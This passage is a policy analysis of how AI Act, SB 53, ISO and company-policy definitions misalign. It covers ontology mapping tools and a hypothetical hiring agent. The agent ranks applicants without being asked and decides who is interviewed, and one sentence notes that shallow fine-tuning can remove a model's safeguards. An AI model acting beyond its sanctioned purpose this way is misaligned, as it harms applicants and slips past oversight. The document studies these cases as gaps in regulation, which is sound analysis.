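Hernandez and colleagues tested TAIR with a program that looks for 32 common design faults, and it found only minor ones, such as missing labels. This kind of test can find a concept that somebody forgot to connect, but it can't show whether the researchers understood the article.

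The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which two of the same researchers published in 2022 with Harshvardhan Pandit, has a narrower subject, the risks of an AI system and the measures that control them. It draws on the proposed AI Act and ISO's risk management standards. In one later application, a record of an energy forecasting system lists manipulation by outsiders as a risk and user training as a control. Although AIRO is based partly on the draft law, Neumaier and colleagues' comparison of vocabularies gives it no credit for "regulatory grounding", because they tested whether its terms trace back to Annex IV of the Act. That annex lists the technical documents that providers of high-risk systems must keep.

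Their own vocabulary, AIDOC-AP, does trace back to that list. It is an "application profile", meaning it mostly reuses terms from existing vocabularies, including AIRO, and adds rules for combining them. The researchers divided Annex IV into 22 requirements and wrote about 50 test questions that must be answerable from a complete record, such as "What is the intended purpose?" and "Are test logs and reports available?"

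Language models then estimated how well the vocabulary could answer the questions for each requirement. The average score across three models rose from 0.62 for the first version to 0.81 for the third. But scores for the first version varied widely between models, from 0.48 to 0.71, and nobody has compared the scores with experts' judgments. The rise is some evidence that the vocabulary improved, but the scores are little evidence of how well it can answer the questions.

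In a practical trial, an ontology engineer converted an energy forecasting system's documents into an AIDOC-AP record with 85 items, including 14 software components and five data sets. This took about ten hours, which is acceptable for a high-risk system, but one trial can't show how well the method would work for a hospital or a bank.

### Article 10 against ISO/IEC 5259

Article 10 of the AI Act governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, including its origin, quality and possible biases. ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for machine learning. If the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard for Article 10, a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply with the article, so it matters how much of the article the series covers.

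Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis (2024), in *Mapping Data Governance Requirements Between the European Union's AI Act and ISO/IEC*, applied the TAIR method to this question. They split the AI Act article into single requirements and recorded who should act on each one and how binding it is, from "shall" down to "can". They first kept the results in a spreadsheet so that lawyers and engineers unfamiliar with ontologies could check them.

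They then added relations that SKOS lacks. A requirement in the standard can completely or partially satisfy one in the Act, and further labels record differences in strictness or definition and the cost of meeting the requirement. These relations suit the purpose better than those in SKOS because a company wants to know whether following the standard will satisfy the law, which it can do even when the two requirements differ in meaning.

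*Harmonizing AI Data Governance*, a later poster by Aiyankovil and Lewis, identifies 22 atomic requirements in Article 10, coincidentally the same number that AIDOC-AP found in Annex IV. These requirements use 74 terms that the Act doesn't define. Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259 contains 135 requirements, many of which bundle several duties, and its terms match the Act's poorly. Pairing each requirement in Article 10 with each one in Part 3 gives 2,970 possible pairs, even before the bundles are split. Direct matches were rare.

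The undefined terms are probably the greater obstacle. For example, Article 10 requires providers to address "the relevant design choices", but the Act doesn't explain which choices are relevant. An analyst has to decide that before checking whether a standard covers them, and two careful analysts could decide differently.

The counts in the 2024 paper are more useful than its individual pairings. Its tables list "provider" and "authorised representative" as narrower kinds of "AI application", although providers and representatives are companies or people and an application is software. The tables also pair bias mitigation with staff competence, and they pair human oversight with the contents of quality reports, although the Act covers human oversight in a different article. Transparency is described in the text as completely satisfying the requirement for data quality management, but a table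 rates the same pair as partial. Both also reverse the question by assessing whether a concept in the Act satisfies the standard. Lewis and colleagues' three basic classes would have exposed the error of listing a provider as a kind of application, since an agent can't be a kind of entity in their scheme.

Aiyankovil and colleagues left evaluating their ontology for later work. Until someone evaluates it, a provider shouldn't rely on any single match in the tables. Their finding that direct matches are rare is easier to believe, partly because they wanted to show that the two texts could fit together.

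Because matches are scarce, the poster proposes "qualified" mappings, which depend on a condition. For example, an analyst could record that a requirement in the standard satisfies one in the Act if future guidance interprets "design choices" in a certain way. If the guidance turns out differently, the analyst knows which matches to revise.

### Hand-made crosswalks and shared glossaries

Most organisations compare documents with a crosswalk, a table that lists passages of one document beside related passages of another. NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024) criticises many cybersecurity and privacy crosswalks for not stating how the passages are related. If a crosswalk links a standard's rule on "identity governance" to NIST's rule on "account management" without explaining the link, readers can't tell whether the rules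 are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap, so they have to read both.

Before experts start a mapping, NIST asks them to write down who will use it and why, which kinds of concept it will cover, which direction it will run and how complete it will be. NIST also advises them to record the strongest direct relations and leave out tenuous ones, rather than map everything. If a document has 10 broad concepts, 100 narrower ones and 1,000 detailed ones, mapping the detailed ones may take far more time than it is worth.

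This advice is good for a security team that wants to find the right page, but less useful to a lawyer looking for gaps. If a crosswalk leaves out weak relations, the lawyer can't tell whether a concept is missing because it has no counterpart, which may indicate a gap in the law, or because the expert skipped it for lack of time.

NIST runs a programme that publishes experts' mappings in a standard form that software can read. NIST has also produced crosswalks between its AI framework and ISO standards, the AI Act and OECD documents. Hernandez and colleagues consider these crosswalks less fine-grained than TAIR. The crosswalks are also much easier to make and read, which may explain why they are more common.

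A glossary is meant to remove differences between definitions rather than record them. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* started with 65 terms that European and American experts had defined together. After a public consultation that drew 34 contributions, the second edition amended 24 of the original terms and added 13. The experts took the lack of comments on 24 original terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. That is weak evidence, since respondents may have concentrated on the terms that affected them.

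The glossary takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD and describes a model as a core component that turns inputs into outputs. Its new and amended entries don't include agent, deployment or modification. Several entries use "deployment" without defining it, including the one on an AI system's life cycle, which lists it as a phase. The entry on reinforcement learning mentions "agent" only as another name for a system that learns from rewards. The experts also set aside comments on terms they had marked as "pending" because laws and official documents had not yet fixed a definition. A glossary made this way will tend to leave out disputed terms, which are the ones a company most needs defined.

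| Tool | What it is good for | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | giving negotiators and drafters common wording | what an existing law means by the same word |
| Crosswalk | finding the relevant passage in a second document | compliance, unless it states the relation |
| Lewis and colleagues' ontology | separating things, activities and responsible parties before a comparison | whether two definitions match |
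| TAIR | tracing a duty to the terms it depends on, and finding undefined ones | how a court will read those terms |
| AI Risk Ontology | recording a system's risks and controls in a common form | whether the controls are adequate |
| AIDOC-AP | checking that a technical file has a place for each required item | whether the contents are true |
| Article 10 mapping | finding duties that a data standard may leave open | conformity with the Act |

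### What an alignment can't settle

A class has fixed conditions, but courts interpret a definition in light of the law's purpose and may change what it covers without changing its wording. The bank's credit score is an AI system on one reading of the European Commission's guidelines and not on another. An engineer who encodes the AI Act's definition has to put the score inside or outside the class, and a single judgment could then make every relation that depends on that choice wrong. Adding a low confidence value doesn't solve this, because 0.6 could mean either that the engineer found the text confusing or that the law is unsettled. It would be more honest and more useful to encode two versions of the class, each labelled with the reading it assumes.

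Two texts can also say nearly the same thing and have different legal effects. The EU-US glossary and the AI Act define an AI system in almost identical words, but the glossary imposes no duties. Changing a single verb can change the legal effect. In a short paper accompanying their poster, Aiyankovil and Lewis take an ISO recommendation that an organisation "should" monitor and improve its data quality and rewrite it so that the AI provider "must" do so. The activity is the same, but a company could follow the original version while treating the activity as optional, so its claim to follow the standard wouldn't prove that it had met the revised requirement.

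One of AIDOC-AP's highest coverage scores, 0.95, is for the declaration of conformity, the document in which a provider states that its system complies. The score means that the vocabulary has suitable terms for recording such a declaration. The provider may still not have signed one, and "conformity" may still have different meanings in the Act and in an ISO standard.

None of these works aligns all three of the terms "agent", "deployment" and "modification". Lewis and colleagues include deployment as a stage and use "agent" for the responsible party. TAIR records the draft Act's terms for market release and substantial change, but neither is among its six matches with the ISO standards. An AIDOC-AP record can list deployment as a stage and include a log of changes, but it doesn't identify which change legally creates a new system. None of the alignments covers the American state laws or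 the companies' safety policies. To compare the three terms across those documents, an analyst would have to write the classes by hand and record, for each relation, who bears the duty and which event triggers it.

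## Where do the mismatches leave gaps or let companies choose their rules?

An analyst can write the classes by hand for a small set of documents. The table compares five concepts from the EU's AI Act with their nearest counterparts in California's SB 53, ISO/IEC 22989 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The relations are this reference's analysis, and no regulator, standards body or company has approved them. Each relation describes the other document's term relative to the EU's, so "broader" means the other term covers everything the EU term does and more.

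| EU AI Act | SB 53 | ISO/IEC 22989 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| general-purpose AI model | "frontier model": overlapping. A chatbot trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations fits only the EU term; a far larger model still in testing may fit only California's | "model": broader. It includes a model that only forecasts the weather | "model": undetermined, because the policy doesn't define it |
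| AI system | "artificial intelligence model": nearly equivalent | "AI system": broader. It includes hand-written loan rules | "AI system": undetermined, for the same reason |
| agent (undefined; treated as an AI system) | no counterpart | "AI agent": overlaps with the EU's "AI system". A translation program fits only the EU term; a thermostat with fixed rules fits only ISO's | no separate class |
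| placing on the market or putting into service | "deploy": overlapping. A charity's free release may fit only California's term; a tool that a Dublin firm builds for its own staff fits only the EU's | "deployment": overlapping. An in-house tool in San Francisco fits only ISO's term; a program on sale that nobody has installed fits only the EU's | "deployment": undetermined |
| substantial modification | "substantially modified": undetermined, because large developers set their own test | no counterpart | "significantly more capable": overlapping. A planned upgrade may fit only Anthropic's term; a new purpose without new abilities fits only the EU's |

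Only one of the 15 relations comes close to equivalence, and it pairs the EU's "system" with California's "model". Overlap is the most common relation, with five of the 15. It is also the easiest to mistake for equivalence, because most products a company checks will fit both terms.

One entry depends on the European Commission's unsettled reading of the AI Act, under which internal use can count as placing a model on the market. If that reading is right, a very large model in testing could fit both the EU term and California's.

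### One hiring agent, five events

A hypothetical hiring agent illustrates the effect of these relations. A San Francisco laboratory with revenue of $3 billion trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its safety policy is worded like Anthropic's. A Berlin company builds the agent on this model and sells it to a public university in Vienna. The agent answers applicants' questions, checks that their files are complete and books interviews. The Berlin company has not classified it as high-risk because the company's documents and advertising consistently exclude selecting or ranking people from the agent's uses.

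The example is set in 2028, after the AI Act's duties for high-risk hiring systems have begun to apply, and assumes that no law changes before then. A mismatch can have four results. It causes a gap if nobody has a duty that the rules were meant to create, double coverage if two sets of rules apply to the same conduct, and a conflict if someone who relies on one document's answer will get another document's answer wrong. Otherwise, the mismatch is harmless.

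| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Who bears the duty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory tests the model internally | covered object disputed; a duty to notify the Commission may have started | frontier model; duties on internal risk have started, but no transparency report is due | laboratory | double coverage, or California alone if the AI Act exempts testing |
| The Berlin company tries the model in a private preview, then uses it with real applicants | model and agent covered; duties have probably started | frontier model; a report is due only if the access wasn't mainly for evaluation | laboratory for the model, Berlin company for the agent | conflict |
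| The Berlin company lightly fine-tunes the model | model and agent covered; no new duty | no new duty | nobody, for the changed model | gap |
| The laboratory replaces the model with a more efficient one | new model covered; duties have started | not a frontier model; no transparency report | laboratory, in the EU only | gap in California |
| The agent starts ranking applicants | AI system; high-risk status disputed | no duty for the agent | the university, the Berlin company or nobody | gap, or a conflict over who is responsible |

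ISO/IEC 22989 provides terms for most of these steps but does not trigger any duties. The laboratory's policy binds only the laboratory, and it covers internal testing only if the laboratory decides that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier models.

Some differences are harmless, such as the two laws' different words for a model's weights. Double coverage can be harmless too. During internal testing, the laboratory may have to notify the Commission that its model has passed 10²⁵ operations and send California summaries of its risk assessments. The two authorities ask for different information, and one may notice something the other misses. Double coverage is wasteful only where both ask for the same facts in different forms.

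The two laws can give different release dates for the private preview. In the first month, the Berlin company tries the model on 600 old applications. In the second, it connects the agent to the university's live mailbox "to see how it copes". Real applicants now rely on the answers, so the company has probably put the agent into service in the EU and must make sure applicants know they are dealing with an AI system. In California, the date depends on why the laboratory gave access. If the contract allowed only evaluation, the laboratory can argue that it hasn't deployed anything, whatever its customer did. A project manager who took the "deployment date" from the laboratory's Californian paperwork would therefore start the European duties too late.

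### A change too small to count and a model too efficient to count

The Berlin company then fine-tunes the model on 20 million tokens of the university's old correspondence. For a model with a trillion weights, this takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The EU's indicative threshold for becoming a model provider would be a third of the original training compute, or 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than 500,000 times as much as the company used.

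Yet Sun and colleagues cite work in which shallow fine-tuning got round a model's safeguards, and they add that much larger updates may change a model's behaviour less. If the fine-tuning here got round the safeguards, the laboratory would have assessed only the original model. The Berlin company is responsible for the agent, but the agent isn't high-risk, so the company has no conformity assessment to repeat. Under California's law, the company isn't a frontier developer. Neither law requires anyone to test the fine-tuned model for lost safeguards.

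Progress in training methods creates the next gap. The laboratory replaces its model with a better one that took only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. This is still above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, so EU law presumes systemic risk and the laboratory must assess it. In California, the new model isn't a frontier model, so the laboratory doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it. The laboratory's own policy may fill the gap if the laboratory finds the new model significantly more capable.

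For the agent, replacing the model has no effect under the rules on substantial modification, which apply only to high-risk systems.

### Ninety applicants and twelve interviews

In May the university advertises a lectureship and receives 90 applications. An administrator tells the agent to fill twelve interview slots. Nobody asks the agent to rank the applicants, but it has to choose between them, so it compares their publications and invites the twelve with the longest lists.

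On the narrowest reading, the agent is still not high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems state that a system whose intended purpose includes none of the listed uses "cannot be classified as high-risk". The provider makes that assessment before release. What the agent did in May would then be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to plan for such misuse.

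The answer changes if the Berlin company advertised the agent as able to run "your whole hiring process", because the draft would then treat ranking as part of the agent's purpose from the start. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it "may set a high bar". The firm notes that many providers of general-purpose AI expressly advertise their products for recruitment and public-sector decisions.

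The draft places foreseeable misuse outside a system's intended purpose, but also uses foreseeability to help decide what that purpose is. The two passages fit together only if foreseeability counts against providers who present their systems as broadly applicable and fail to exclude high-risk uses consistently, whereas the Berlin company did exclude them.

The remaining possibility is that the university became the provider of a high-risk system. Its administrator set a task that required selection, so a regulator could say that the university changed the agent's purpose. This is the most convincing reading, because the numbers made a choice between applicants unavoidable. Oddly, though, the university would then have a provider's duties for software it didn't build, and the Berlin company could refuse to hand over its documentation because it had ruled out high-risk uses. Schnurr notes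 that the separate duty on component suppliers has no such exception, so that duty might still oblige the company to help.

The university would also have missed the deadline for assessing the agent's effects on fundamental rights. From 2 December 2027, some organisations, including public bodies, must make this assessment before they start using a high-risk system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they will have to use an official template, now in draft, and send the results to the national authority. The university had no reason to make an assessment because it bought a booking tool. By the time a regulator decided that the agent was high-risk, it would already have chosen the candidates.

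The 78 rejected applicants still have some protection under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects. Nannini and colleagues list it among the rules that recruitment agents trigger. Whether it applies depends on what happened to the applicants, not on how the Berlin company described its product.

### Clearview's algorithm and its database

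The example shows that companies could exploit such openings, but it isn't evidence that they do. The best-documented case of a company benefiting from a boundary between components involves facial recognition.

Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of faces from public websites. Its algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a faceprint. Two photographs of the same person give similar faceprints, so the software can identify a stranger by comparing a new faceprint with those in its database. According to Sun and colleagues, the database covered more than 50 billion images by 2024.

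The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued Clearview in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data. Clearview denied the claims. The court approved a settlement on 11 May 2022, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), a university's record of the case. JURIST's *Clearview AI settles lawsuit over facial recognition privacy* (2022) quotes the terms, which permanently bar Clearview from giving private companies and individuals "paid or free access to the Clearview database", with limited exceptions. Government agencies could still use it. However, Clearview had to stop selling access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*.

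The settlement restricted sales of Clearview's database but not of its algorithm. In Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business*, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company had told the court it would keep supplying the algorithm to commercial customers "without the database". He cited unlocking phones and boarding aircraft as examples of how people use facial recognition, and said Clearview's sales would depend on consent.

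Sun and colleagues go further in their introduction, writing that Clearview answered regulators by calling the algorithm a neutral component, separate from the data, and was "as a result" able to keep operating in most of the United States. Their case study shows that the settlement treated the algorithm and the database as separable, but not that Clearview's argument persuaded anyone to do so. The plaintiffs' complaint concerned faceprints, which are what the Illinois law protects, so a settlement about the database would be expected even without that argument.

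The separation also has a practical basis. The AI Act distinguishes biometric identification, which searches a database for a person, from biometric verification, which checks one person against data they provided earlier. An airline that compares a passenger's face with her passport needs only verification, which doesn't require 50 billion images of other people.

But removing the database doesn't remove the scraped photographs' influence. Sun and colleagues describe the system as trained on such images, and they count training data as part of the model. A customer who buys the algorithm alone may therefore still benefit from photographs that people never agreed to provide. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia took a broader view than the settlement, holding that the faceprints were biometric data about identifiable people.

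Clearview kept a product that the settlement did not restrict and said it would sell the product. These accounts do not show that Clearview divided its product to escape the law.

### Contested cases and mere opportunities

The developers of the companion app AlienChat used the boundary between model and system as a defence at trial. The defence failed, and they have appealed. It is also disputed whether OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident, which may not have met the definition of a serious incident. Neither case shows a company designing a product around a definition.

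Evidence that companies deliberately stay below compute thresholds is weaker still. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but efficient training also saves money, and the company has published a framework for complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily check. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about compute.

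Relabelling is hard to interpret, even when it is easy to document. When OpenAI and Anthropic renamed their model cards "system cards", their products had also grown, and the new title didn't move either company into a lighter set of rules. Labels for agents could give companies a better opportunity to choose their rules. Osmond and Jego argue that reserving "agentic AI" for the most autonomous systems gives a "safe harbour" to simpler agents that already use tools and act over several steps. This is hypothetical for now, because they also find no widely adopted, binding definition of "agentic AI" for a seller to avoid.

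A provider might also split a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. The Commission's draft guidelines would assess such parts together, which shows that officials foresaw the tactic but doesn't show that anyone has used it. Schnurr points out that, under the rule on substantial modification, a change can move a system out of the high-risk class as well as into it. A vendor that really removes the ranking function from its hiring tool is using the law as intended, but if it sells the same function as a separate add-on, the draft rule on split products should apply.

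Companies have openly delayed releases in the EU. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features there, and a month later Meta said the same of a new version of its Llama model that could process images as well as text. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and Meta blamed uncertainty over data protection. Neither complained about how the AI Act defines a model or a system. Such announcements can also pressure regulators, so the stated reasons may be incomplete. A company that keeps its product out of the EU avoids the rules there but loses the market, which it could keep by finding a more lightly regulated category for the product.

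### Should every law use the same definitions?

Many of these mismatches are arguably deliberate. SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, so it selects models by the scale of their training. The AI Act is largely product-safety law, so it selects systems by their use. A standard gives engineers a common vocabulary, and a company's policy deals with what its own models can do. Sun and colleagues cite a review by Matthijs Maas that found 101 definitions for 69 terms related to advanced AI. Maas distinguishes three purposes for definitions: to describe technology, to describe its place in society, and to regulate it. A definition that works well for one purpose may be useless for another.

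The AI Act and California's law would each work worse with the other's definition of "deployment". If both used California's, the Vienna university could build a ranking tool for its own staff without deploying anything, and the applicants would lose the AI Act's protection. If both counted first use by anyone as deployment, a Californian laboratory might have to publish a transparency report as soon as its own engineers started using a model.

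This is a good argument for different definitions, but companies shouldn't be left to work out how the definitions relate. When two laws use one word differently, somebody should state which meaning applies to which question. The Commission's draft guidelines do this for "safety component". In Schnurr's comparison, the AI Act's original definition covered danger to people or property. The definition in the EU's Machinery Regulation covers only danger to people, and the machine must be able to work without the component or with an ordinary one in its place. The draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition as independent and make it the only test of whether AI in a machine is high-risk.

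That settles the classification, but a manufacturer must still use both meanings when it carries out its duties under the two laws. Schnurr would like legislators to align such terms in the long run, which makes sense where the difference serves no purpose. For example, California or Illinois would probably lose nothing by adopting the other's exception for evaluating a model. SB 53's aims also don't require "substantially modified" to mean something different at each company.

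### Three remedies

Legislators could adopt one shared definition of each term. Regulators could publish official mappings between the existing definitions. Or the law could assign duties based on who controls a part of the product or what a model can do, regardless of the labels used. The table shows how each remedy would apply to the hiring agent.

| Problem | One shared definition | Official mapping | Duties tied to control or capability |
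|---|---|---|---|
| Two authorities require information about the same tests | doesn't merge the duties | could let one document serve both where they ask for the same facts | little effect |
| A preview has two possible release dates | gives one date, but may weaken one of the laws | warns both companies that the dates differ | duties start for whoever connects real applicants |
| Nobody has to test the fine-tuned model | little effect | records the gap | the Berlin company tests what it changed |
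| A better model falls below 10²⁶ operations | helps only if the shared threshold is lower | records the gap | tests of the model's abilities bring it back in |
| The agent ranks applicants without instructions | little effect | records the dispute | the university checks the access it gave; the Berlin company limits what the agent can do |

A shared definition is most useful for setting the outer boundary of a law. Governments were able to agree on the OECD's definition of an AI system, but agreeing on wording is not enough, because whether the definition covers a credit score still depends on the guidance. Sun and colleagues describe a layered approach, in which the statute sets the outer limit and secondary rules supply the detail. They also advise legislators to follow technical usage where experts agree, and to invent a new term where no existing one fits. For example, a law could use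 "released package" for a model together with its filters and prompts, and leave the word "model" to engineers.

Official mappings are quicker, because regulators could publish them without changing any statute. A useful mapping would match terms and also state who has the duty, which event starts it and whether meeting one rule satisfies the other. The state frontier laws already contain a simple version, which lets developers meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule. But a mapping can only describe the law. If California has no rule for companies that build agents, the most accurate entry is "no counterpart", which would not help the applicants in the example.

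Only the third remedy closes the gaps. It also fits Sun and colleagues' view that the distinction between models and systems is useful only as long as it follows real differences in control. In the hiring agent, the laboratory controls the original weights, the Berlin company controls the fine-tuning and the tools, and the university controls access to its applications, so each could have a duty for its own part. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions in software outside the model, where the model's output can't override them. The Berlin company could give the agent access to the calendar and the list of missing documents, but not to the applicants' publications. The agent could still have chosen the wrong twelve people to invite, perhaps by taking the first twelve to apply, but it couldn't have ranked applicants by their publications.

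The main difficulty is that several organisations can control the same outcome. The laboratory could have trained the model to ask before choosing between people, the Berlin company could have blocked the task, and the administrator could have supplied twelve names. A rule that made all three responsible for everything would bring back the double coverage that definitions are meant to prevent. The duties would have to be specific. For example, a rule could require whoever gives an agent access to job applications to review what it does with them in the first month.

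Such a rule could also cover too many people. Schnurr describes a university whose lecturers use a general assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, but mark the work themselves. The lecturers control the assistant, and assessing students is on the AI Act's high-risk list, but giving the university all of a provider's duties would be disproportionate. A duty to check the model answers before using them would be enough.

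A laboratory can't run capability tests before it trains a model, so California could keep its threshold of 10²⁶ operations as an early warning and also cover any model that performs as well as those above it. The legislature would then need to name the tests and decide who runs them, because a laboratory that chose its own tests could again decide whether the law applied to it.
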